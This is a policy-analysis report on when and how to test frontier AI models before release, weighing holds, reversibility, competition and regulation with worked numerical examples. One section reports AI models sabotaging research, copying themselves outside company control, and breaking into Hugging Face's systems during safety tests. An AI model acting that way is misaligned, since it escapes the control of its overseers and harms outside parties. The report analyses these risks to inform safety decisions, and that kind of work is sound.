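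Evaluations that involve people usually take longer than automated ones. For Claude Opus 4, the expert questioning and the trial of weapons plans each took no more than three days, but AISI's most thorough tier takes several weeks. Laboratory trials, in which novices attempt real biological procedures with a model's help, are more realistic than trials of written plans, but a developer would have to recruit and train the participants and wait for the experiments to finish. A developer could hardly complete such a trial while one model is on hold. The trial makes more sense as research that informs decisions about many later models, and its value is then the sum of what it adds to each decision.

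### Short windows and early tests

Outside testers often have less time than they want. In July 2026 Axios reported that some were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Many also share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the connection's usage limits keep them from running large evaluations in the time they have.

A shorter test can be worth as much as a longer one. In the running example, the six-week test has a sensitivity of 80%, and a one-week test is worth at least as much if its sensitivity is at least 62%. If the shorter window cuts the sensitivity to 50%, the developer saves five weeks but the test is worth 4.5 units less. Whether a few days are enough therefore depends on what the testers would find in the remaining weeks, and the developer can ask them about this before setting the window.

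Usage limits are harder to justify, because they make the same evidence take longer to gather. Suppose the limit allows ten attempts a week and the developer holds back the system during testing. The best number of attempts in step two's example then falls from 59 to 37, and the chance of exposing a dangerous model falls from 95% to 85%. Raising the limit would use some of the developer's computing power, but it would make the evaluation faster and more sensitive.

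Governments may also want time with a model. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In the running example, at a 4% probability of danger, delaying release by 30 days loses about 6 units, but there is no loss if the developer needs that time anyway for its own tests or launch preparations.

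Any test that finishes before the system is ready for release also has zero cost of delay, which is a strong reason to start early. But later training may change the system, so an early test can miss a danger that appears only in the final version. An early test with no hold is still worth more than the six-week test of the final version if it flags at least 59% of the systems that turn out dangerous and has the same false-alarm rate. A developer can also test early and then use a short final test to check what has changed.

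### Harm from a model inside the company

The hold calculation assumes that a dangerous system does no harm until the public can use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives three reasons to doubt this. Someone could steal the model and use it without safeguards. Employees could misuse it. The model could also pursue goals of its own while the company is using it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Some of this could happen during training, before any pre-release test begins.

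Theft is also harder to undo than the other two. A company can withdraw public access to stop misuse by outsiders, and switch the model off to stop internal use. But as METR points out, thieves can still take a trained model that nobody is using, unless the company's security is good enough to stop them.

Most of these dangers would also exist if the developer released the system, so they don't automatically count against a hold, but they do reduce what a release test can achieve. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 units of harm from a dangerous system come from theft and internal use, whatever the developer decides about release, so that restriction prevents only 900. At a 4% probability of danger, the six-week test is then worth 15.4 units instead of 18.8, and the break-even probability rises from 4.8% to 5.3%. The remaining harm averages 4 units per system, and the test can reduce it only if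 the developer would also respond to a flag by limiting internal use or improving security.

A developer deciding about internal use is in the same position as EPA's regulator. If staff keep using the model during the evaluation, the harm continues, and a slow test can be worse than acting on what the company already knows. The developer can avoid this by limiting internal use until the result comes in, though this slows work. METR recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used internally, improve monitoring and security, and tell the public what they are doing.

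Some tests have themselves caused harm. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety tests in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal evaluations.

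This risk reduces the value of the evaluation. If a system has a 4% probability of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm during the test, the expected harm is 0.04 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2 units, which lowers the value of the six-week test from 18.8 to 16.8. At a 10% probability of danger, the expected harm is 5 units, and the value falls from 15.6 to 10.6. A hold sacrifices the least value for the systems that look most dangerous, but their tests also need the strongest containment. Spending more on containment is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than it costs, including any extra weeks it adds to the hold.

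## Step five: ask what can be undone and what use would teach

Step four assumed that the developer holds the system until the test is finished. A developer who can take a system back can instead release it now, test it at the same time, and withdraw it if the test flags it.

In the running example, with a 4% probability of danger and a six-week test, using the system during the test loses 40 × 6/25 = 9.6 units. For the other 19 weeks, the developer acts on the result and loses 9.7 units, the same as if the system had been held during the test. The total loss is 19.3 units, so testing during release gains 20.7 units over releasing with no test, slightly more than the 18.8 gained by holding the system until the test ends. But if the developer cannot withdraw the system, a flag comes too late to change anything, and the test gains nothing.

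| Probability of danger | Hold, then decide | Release, test, withdraw if flagged | Release for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −7.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 4% | 18.8 | 20.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 2.4 | −55 |

The figures are gains over the best choice without a test, before subtracting the cost of the work. Holding the system for testing and testing it during release differ only in whether it is in use for the first six weeks, so the break-even probability is still 4.8%. The developer should leave the system in use during testing if the probability is below that and hold it if the probability is higher.

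At 4% the choice is close, and small changes can reverse it. If there is a 10% chance that withdrawal will fail, the gain from testing during release falls to 18.6, just below the gain from the hold. The example spreads the harm evenly over time, so a dangerous system does 240 units in the first six weeks. If it did 300 in those weeks, with later harm unchanged, the hold would also be better.

### Option value

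In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Because development is permanent and waiting keeps both choices open, they concluded that a decision-maker should count the lost flexibility against development, even if indifferent to risk. Working separately that year, Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages, as if no more information were coming, will choose the irreversible action too often. Economists use the term option value, or quasi-option value, for the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

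Suppose the developer in the running example cannot undo a release. Releasing now loses 40 units, while holding for six weeks and then releasing regardless of the test result loses 41.9. A developer who forgets that a result is coming compares only these two options and releases now. If the developer instead holds and then releases only if the system passes, it expects to lose 21.2 units. The option value is the difference between 41.9 and 21.2, which is 20.7 units. This equals the gain from testing during a reversible release because in both cases the developer uses the result to decide what to do for the same 19 weeks.

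Option value exists only if something will be learned. The ability to withdraw a system gains nothing if nobody is testing or monitoring it.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends mostly on who has its weights, the numbers set during training. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can block an account, add a safeguard or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, copy them and train them further. The developer can stop offering the file but cannot get the copies back.

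Even the release of a hosted model is only partly reversible. The developer can switch the model off to prevent further harm, but that does not undo a cyberattack it has already helped someone carry out.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing an irreversible release, an open-weight model. It had already postponed the launch in June for a reason unrelated to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) reported that the company had come upon something "unexpected and quite amazing". On July 11, about a week before the new launch date, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, also said that the model "can't be deprecated",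 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

Altman gave no new date and did not specify the tests. OpenAI released the model in August as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company retrained the larger version to test whether someone intent on harm could bring it up to OpenAI's High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model stayed below that level. OpenAI also checked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most evaluations another open model already had the same or nearly the same score.

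Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even the versions of gpt-oss retrained for harm did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. They thought gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. According to the paper, these results contributed to the decision to release. The criterion favors testing like this, done while the company could still change its mind.

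Testing also has to cover more when a release can't be undone. If someone finds a better way to draw out a hosted model's abilities next year, the developer can respond, but evaluators of an open model have to anticipate what people will manage to do with it for as long as copies circulate. The harm can also outlast the model's useful life. If that doubled the loss from releasing a dangerous system, a developer who put the probability of danger at 4% would be above the break-even probability and should not release the weights without further evidence.

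### Waiting to learn

So far the developer has learned from a test that works equally well before or after release. Economists have asked the same question about whole technologies, and their answers depend on whether society can learn about the dangers without using the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when

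gain from using it now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck with it.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that a sector could not switch back. The loss from being stuck includes the old technology's forgone future output and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in the model. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

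Each year without a disaster slightly lowers *μ*, so more sectors should adopt. Adoption should start in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and, under reasonable conditions, speed up as the others join. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, the average wait is 20 years if one is coming, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one.

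If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the model assumes that damage grows along with capability. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the beginning loses a smaller share of it.

These periods are long largely because people learn slowly in the example. The odds of a disaster are multiplied by e^(−*λt*) after *t* years, so at *λ* = 0.05 they halve about every 14 years. A developer with a six-week test that divides the odds by 4.5 after a pass can learn much faster, so the example doesn't show how long a single release should wait.

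### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. They made this assumption partly for simplicity, and acknowledged that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes the assumption and gets a different answer.

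In Gans's two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period, sees whether harm appears, and chooses again for the second. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. If the technology is harmful, full adoption also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that a harmful technology shows its harm in the first period equals the share of the economy using it, so the planner learns nothing without adoption and finds out for certain whether the technology is harmful with full adoption.

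If the planner can reverse adoption, adopting everywhere at once is worthwhile as long as

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* ≥ 0,

where *μ* is the probability of harm and *δ* is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second, when the planner continues only if the technology has turned out to be safe. The condition holds up to *μ* = (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but this payoff gives a plus.)

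Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and both periods count equally. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if the probability of harm were 25% or less. Learning from use in the first period raises that limit to 40%. At 30%, the planner should accept an expected loss of 0.2 times the benefit in the first period for an expected gain of 0.7 times the benefit in the second.

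If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use can justify adopting either less or more at first. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20% should start with two-thirds of the economy instead of all of it, so that the remaining third can stay out if the news is bad. At 27%, a planner who would otherwise adopt nothing should start with 45%, because good news would justify expanding adoption. At 30%, the planner should not start at all.

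Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which people can discover harm without adopting the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption, compared with adoption by a planner who cannot learn. An optimist is a planner who would adopt without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
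|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | adopt more | optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| Lab learning | no change | optimists adopt less, pessimists don't change |

Acemoglu and Lensman consider the situation in the bottom right corner, where the case for waiting is strongest. That case weakens if people can undo adoption or can learn only by using the technology. So the two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and they disagree mostly about facts that will vary from one danger to another.

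### Which dangers does use reveal?

Gans expects learning in the lab to work best where a product behaves there much as it does outside, as with many drugs and building materials. It works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, can look harmless in a short trial and still change behavior once everyone is using it. In a related paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans again assumes that harms are discovered mainly in technologies that people have adopted. His model finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards usually works better than restricting them in advance.

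Some faults in AI models are like this. One is the faked web searches in step three, which turned out to be far more common in public use than OpenAI's simulation had predicted. Learning this from the released product did little damage, and OpenAI could correct the fault afterwards.

Watching a system in use is a much worse way to learn about catastrophic risks, because the first clear sign may be the catastrophe itself. It can also miss misuse, since someone planning an attack doesn't report how helpful the model was, and months may pass before there is anything to notice. A first month without reported problems is good evidence about faults that users would have complained about by then, but weak evidence about the risk of biological weapons.

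The running example shows roughly how much learning by use can justify. Suppose that six weeks of public use, together with the test, would flag 95% of dangerous systems instead of 80%, and that the developer can reliably withdraw the system. At a 4% probability of danger, testing during release is worth 25.2 units, compared with 18.8 for a hold. The probability below which the developer should release during the test rises from 4.8% to 8.7%. Like Gans's pessimist, a developer who would otherwise restrict the system should sometimes release it to learn, but only if the probability of danger is not much above break-even.

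### Limited release

A developer can also release the system to a small group first, but this isn't always a sensible compromise. If harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the number of users, and the small group reveals nothing that a test would miss, the value of a limited release is an average of the values of holding the system and releasing it to everyone, so one of those two options is at least as good.

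A limited release is more attractive if a small group of users can reveal most of what the whole public would. Suppose a tenth of the users are enough to raise the sensitivity to 95%.

| Probability of danger | Hold and test | Release to everyone and test | Release to a tenth of users and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18.8 | 25.2 | 23.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 13.8 | 25.7 |

At 4% the developer should still release the system to everyone, because restricting the other users' access loses slightly more than it saves. At 10% the limited release is by far the best choice. It exposes few people to a system that is probably safe but too risky to release widely, and it provides the evidence for deciding whether to release it to everyone else.

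Medicine has a formal version of this. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on treatments, can recommend that doctors use a promising treatment only in research, so patients get it by joining a study. Approving it for everyone and running the study alongside may not work, because patients who can get the treatment anyway have less reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else. General approval could therefore prevent the study from producing the evidence, and it would also be hard to reverse.

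Acemoglu and Lensman propose something similar for technologies, a "regulatory sandbox" in which sectors with little potential for harm may adopt them freely while others must wait until a set date. They prove that some such sandbox is better than leaving firms to themselves if firms do not bear all the damage they cause.

AI developers have mostly chosen their first users for reasons other than what they could learn from them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies and agencies under Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the aim was to let them fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Choosing defenders makes sense even if nobody learns anything,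 because they get an unusually large share of the benefit and pose little of the danger. Their use can show how a model behaves in real work, but it reveals little about misuse because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so a developer still needs testers who will attack the safeguards.

### The June 2026 restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

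Withdrawal was quick. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that the formal letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m. and that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

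In this report's terms, this was a hold on a system already in use, combined with a repair. Both sides expected to keep examining the problem but disagreed about whether the public should have the model in the meantime. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and argued it did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Since Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours, the reasoning in the running example would support leaving it in use if the probability of danger was below break-even and suspending it otherwise. The government never published an estimate of that probability, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern.

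Testing during those weeks could answer specific questions, such as whether the reported method gave users anything new. Anthropic found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could do the same things. It also trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

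No amount of testing in 19 days could show that nobody would find another way around the safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking them before the launch without finding a method that worked broadly, and Anthropic believed perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. If the government had required such proof, no result could have ended the restriction, and further testing would have been worthless for this decision.

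The repair's new classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the model had become worse since its first release. Some of the loss caused by the restriction therefore continued after access returned.

### What the wait cost

There is no good public figure for what the 19 days cost. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its listing prospectus that measures like the June order could seriously harm its reputation. The company's warning of "material revenue losses" concerns the Pentagon dispute that began in February. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of annualized revenue for May 2027 at $93 billion after the order.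 It lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the controls ended. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that the lasting financial damage to Anthropic was modest.

Delay costs the developer revenue, but users may have lost more. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 weaknesses, which it fixed in one version of the browser. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter arguing that the restriction could slow the people who repair such flaws before attackers exploit them. The restriction was meant to improve cybersecurity, so any slowdown in repairs has to be subtracted from whatever protection it provided.

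Some effects of the restriction may also be hard to reverse. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that it would drive foreign customers from American companies to Chinese ones. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. Access came back on July 1, but knowing that the government could remove it overnight may still affect customers' choices. A restricted model can be released later, but some of the benefits of releasing it will have been lost.

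### Why the motive matters

The administration and its critics disagree about why it issued the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, in which the government had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat.

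Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised two earlier presidents, thought the real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that traces the conflict to before Fable 5's release, when Anthropic added 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling Is Targeted* covers the complaint that the government singled out Anthropic.

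The value of the testing depended on what officials wanted. If they wanted a particular weakness repaired, evidence that the repair worked could change their decision, and getting it sooner was valuable. If they wanted to punish Anthropic or gain more control over its releases, a test of the safeguards could not have achieved either aim. The outcome fits both accounts, because Anthropic improved the classifier before the controls ended but also promised the government earlier access to future models, more computing power for joint research and staff to work alongside its testers.

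## Step six: account for competitors and for who bears the loss

In the running example so far, the developer weighs everyone's losses equally and has no competitors. In practice, most of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on other people, and several companies are usually building similar systems. Competition can change the value of a test because a developer that waits may lose customers, a rival's release may cause the same harm anyway, and other developers may learn something about their own systems from the test.

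### Losing customers during a hold

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared safety rules for the industry, partly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI said that its own pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Suppose each week of a hold also sends customers to a rival permanently, which costs the developer 4 units of profit. This loss is separate from the benefits that users miss while they wait, which step four covered. A six-week hold then costs the developer another 24 units. The test was worth only 18.8 units after subtracting those missed benefits, so the developer releases the system untested.

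But the rival gains most of what the developer loses. The test is still worth about 18.8 units to society, or slightly more, because customers who switch don't go without a system during the hold. A developer's lost market share should count as a social loss only if it leads to something worse than a change of supplier, such as a less careful company taking the lead.

### Harm that would happen anyway

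Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway, given what others have released. Suppose a rival already offers a comparable system, so that restricting this one would prevent only 30% of the harm, or 300 units instead of 1,000. Restricting a safe system still loses 50. At a 4% probability of danger, the test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate is now worth

EVSI = 0.04 × 0.8 × 300 − 0.96 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.8 units,

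down from 27.2. The break-even probability rises from 4.8% to 14.3%. Holding the system for six weeks to run the test would be 5 units worse than releasing it immediately. If the developer can reliably withdraw the system, testing it during release is still worth 3.6 units.

But a rival that would do the same harm would probably also provide some of the same benefit. If its system makes up for 70% of what users would lose, restricting a safe system loses 15 units instead of 50. The break-even probability goes back to 4.8%, and the test is worth 8.2 units. A developer that argues a rival will cause the harm anyway should therefore also estimate how much of the benefit the rival will provide. The developer has a reason to leave this out, because it doesn't recover its lost revenue when users find a substitute.

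The 30% figure also needs evidence. OpenAI gathered this kind of evidence before releasing gpt-oss by comparing the model's biological capabilities with those of existing open models. Such a comparison can be worth doing because anyone can test a public model, and the result may show that an expensive evaluation of the new one is unnecessary. It is less reliable when the rival's model is hosted, because the rival might later strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model, and the harm would then no longer happen without the new release.

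### When two developers face the same danger

Marginal risk can mislead developers who each take the other's release as given. Suppose two developers have similar systems, with a 10% chance that both are dangerous and a 90% chance that both are safe. If the systems are dangerous, releasing both causes 1,000 units of harm, releasing only one causes 700, and releasing neither causes none. Each restriction of a safe system loses 50 units.

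| What the developers do | Expected harm | Expected loss from needless restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One releases, one restricts | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| Both restrict | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Even a developer who counts all the harm to everyone does better to release if the other developer is going to release, and to restrict if the other is going to restrict. So two public-spirited companies could both release, each correctly giving the other's release as its reason, although both would prefer that neither did. They could avoid this by each promising to restrict if the other does, provided each can check that the other is keeping its promise.

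Sharing test results is worth even more here. If one developer runs the test and acts on it while the other releases regardless, the expected loss falls from 100 to 80.5, a gain of 19.5 units. If both act on the result, the loss falls to 29, a gain of 71. An evaluation that takes the equivalent of 30 units to run would therefore be well worth running for the pair, but not for one developer acting alone. Each might still wait for the other to fund it. The gain also depends on the two systems sharing the danger, and finding a flaw in one company's training data may reveal nothing about its rival's model.

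### What developers' policies say about rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic account for competitors in their safety policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

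The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI was still applying the framework to its model Astra, which the company's *Path to Astra* places at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The version that took effect in July 2026 argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of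 competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

If Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain why in a published risk report. There it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when it thinks they add little to the total.

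Another commitment applies when Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

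The case for such provisions is that a restriction should be judged by the harm it prevents, and a developer that restricts its system when a less protected equivalent is already available may prevent very little. The objection is that every company can make this argument about the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which reviewed 12 companies' policies, warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken standards over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, raised a similar worry that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow.

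Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. If so, the new policy makes an existing exception more visible.

The two-developer example suggests that both sides are partly right, because each company can be correct about its own marginal risk while all of them together choose the worse outcome. Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions make the reasoning easier to scrutinize, but each company judges for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable. The conditions would do more to prevent a collective decline in safeguards if someone outside the companies made that comparison.

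### Who bears the harm

A developer may undervalue a test even if it has no competitors. Suppose it would bear only 10% of the harm from a dangerous system, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but all the lost benefit from restricting a safe one. It would then lose 100 units by releasing a dangerous system and 50 by restricting a safe one, so it would restrict the system only if the probability of danger were above 33%. A flag raises that probability only to 25%, so the developer would release the system whatever the test showed. The test is therefore worth nothing to the developer, although it is still worth 27.2 units to society.

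| Share of the harm the developer bears | Value of the test to the developer | What the developer does if the test costs 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | skips it, and would ignore a flag |
| 30% | 4.8 | skips it, but would act on a flag |
| 50% | 11.2 | buys it and acts on a flag |
| 100% | 27.2 | buys it and acts on a flag |

The test is worth 4.8 units to a developer who bears 30% of the harm, the same as when restriction prevents only 30% of it. If most of the harm would happen anyway, the test is worth less to society as well, but if most of it falls on other people, the test is worth less only to the developer.

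The remedy depends on the developer's share of the harm. Between 15% and 46%, the developer would act on a flag but wouldn't pay 10 units for the test, so a government or charity could solve the problem by paying for it. Below 15%, even a free test achieves nothing, because the developer would ignore a flag. In that case, society gets its 27.2 units only if somebody else makes the release decision or the developer becomes liable for more of the harm.

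Making a flag binding solves this problem but can give the developer a reason not to test. If a rule forces a developer who bears 10% of the harm to restrict every flagged system, testing reduces the harm it bears by 3.2 units but reduces its benefit by 4.8 units, leaving it 1.6 units worse off than if it had not tested. A rule that sets what happens after a bad result therefore also needs to require the test and specify how thorough it must be.

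### Private and social value

Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that information can also be worth more to the person who has it than to society. In his example, everyone will receive 200 units of corn next year if things go well and 80 if they go badly, and people can trade promises to deliver corn in either case. Someone who secretly learns that things will go well can sell their now worthless claim to the 80 units at the old price and use the money to buy another 133 units of good-year corn. This large gain comes entirely from other people.

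If everyone learned the news at once, prices would adjust and each person would end up with the same 200 units as before. Hirshleifer concluded that a community like this should pay nothing for the information. Public news becomes valuable once people can change what they produce, for example by moving investment toward the kind of year that is coming. Even then, private knowledge can be worth far more to its holder than public knowledge is to anyone.

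He also gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to stage and yields $5 worth of knowledge about breeding. An owner sure of having the faster horse might expect to win $90 in bets. That isn't enough to pay for the race, but several equally confident owners could stage it together, and society would spend $100 to learn something worth $5.

AI companies have reason to produce benchmark results that put one model narrowly ahead of another, because these can move customers and share prices even if they don't lead anyone to build or use AI more safely. Companies have too little reason to test for dangerous capabilities, because most of the value goes to people who don't pay for the tests. A large total budget for evaluation is therefore weak evidence that developers are spending enough on the tests that matter to a release decision. Hirshleifer thought one could not say in general whether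 there would be too much or too little private research, because the incentives that push it up and down have no fixed relation to each other.

### An applicant and a regulator

Regulators often rely on evidence that the applicant gathers and pays for. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that wants approval whether its product is good or bad, and a regulator who wants to approve only good ones. Evidence arrives gradually, and both sides see it. The company pays for as long as the research continues, so it keeps going only while the chance of persuading the regulator is worth the cost.

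In the simplest version, the company can apply once and the regulator can only say yes or no. The company stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for approval. A regulator who uses the losses in the running example will approve a system once its probability of danger falls to the break-even 4.8%. If the probability starts at 10%, testing is free and nobody is in a hurry, the company tests until the probability either falls to 4.8% or rises to 100%.

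Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous. The regulator approves 945, of which 45 are dangerous, and rejects the other 55. The 45 dangerous systems cause 45,000 units of harm. Rejecting all 1,000 systems without any evidence would also have lost 45,000 units, because 900 of them were safe. The evidence is accurate, but the company stopped collecting it at the point that suited the company. As a result, the testing raised the company's chance of approval from zero to 94.5% and left the regulator no better off.

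A regulator who can ask for more evidence will set a higher standard because someone else pays for it. But a higher standard makes the company give up sooner when early results are bad, so some good products never reach the market. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides gain when the regulator commits to a standard in advance. The best standard is somewhat more lenient than the one the regulator would otherwise insist on, because it keeps the company from abandoning its research too early.

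They compare these arrangements with the history of American drug regulation. Companies once chose what evidence to present and when. A 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed 106 people, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a formal role and, over time, the power to ask for more evidence. After thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad, amendments in 1962 let the agency set standards before research began.

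The best arrangement depends on the cost of research. If testing is free and delay does no harm, setting a standard in advance produces all the evidence and prevents every mistake. If research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, total welfare is higher when the company decides when to apply and the regulator can only accept or refuse. The regulator's standards are then too strict because it ignores the company's research costs and gain from approval, both of which Henry and Ottaviani count in welfare.

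This defense of letting the company choose is weaker for AI. In the model, a drug company does research only to get the approval it needs to sell its product, so an AI developer that can release without approval would do no testing. The model also assumes that the regulator sees all the results, so it leaves out the advantage a developer gains if it can run several evaluations and publish only the reassuring ones.

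### Who should choose and who should pay

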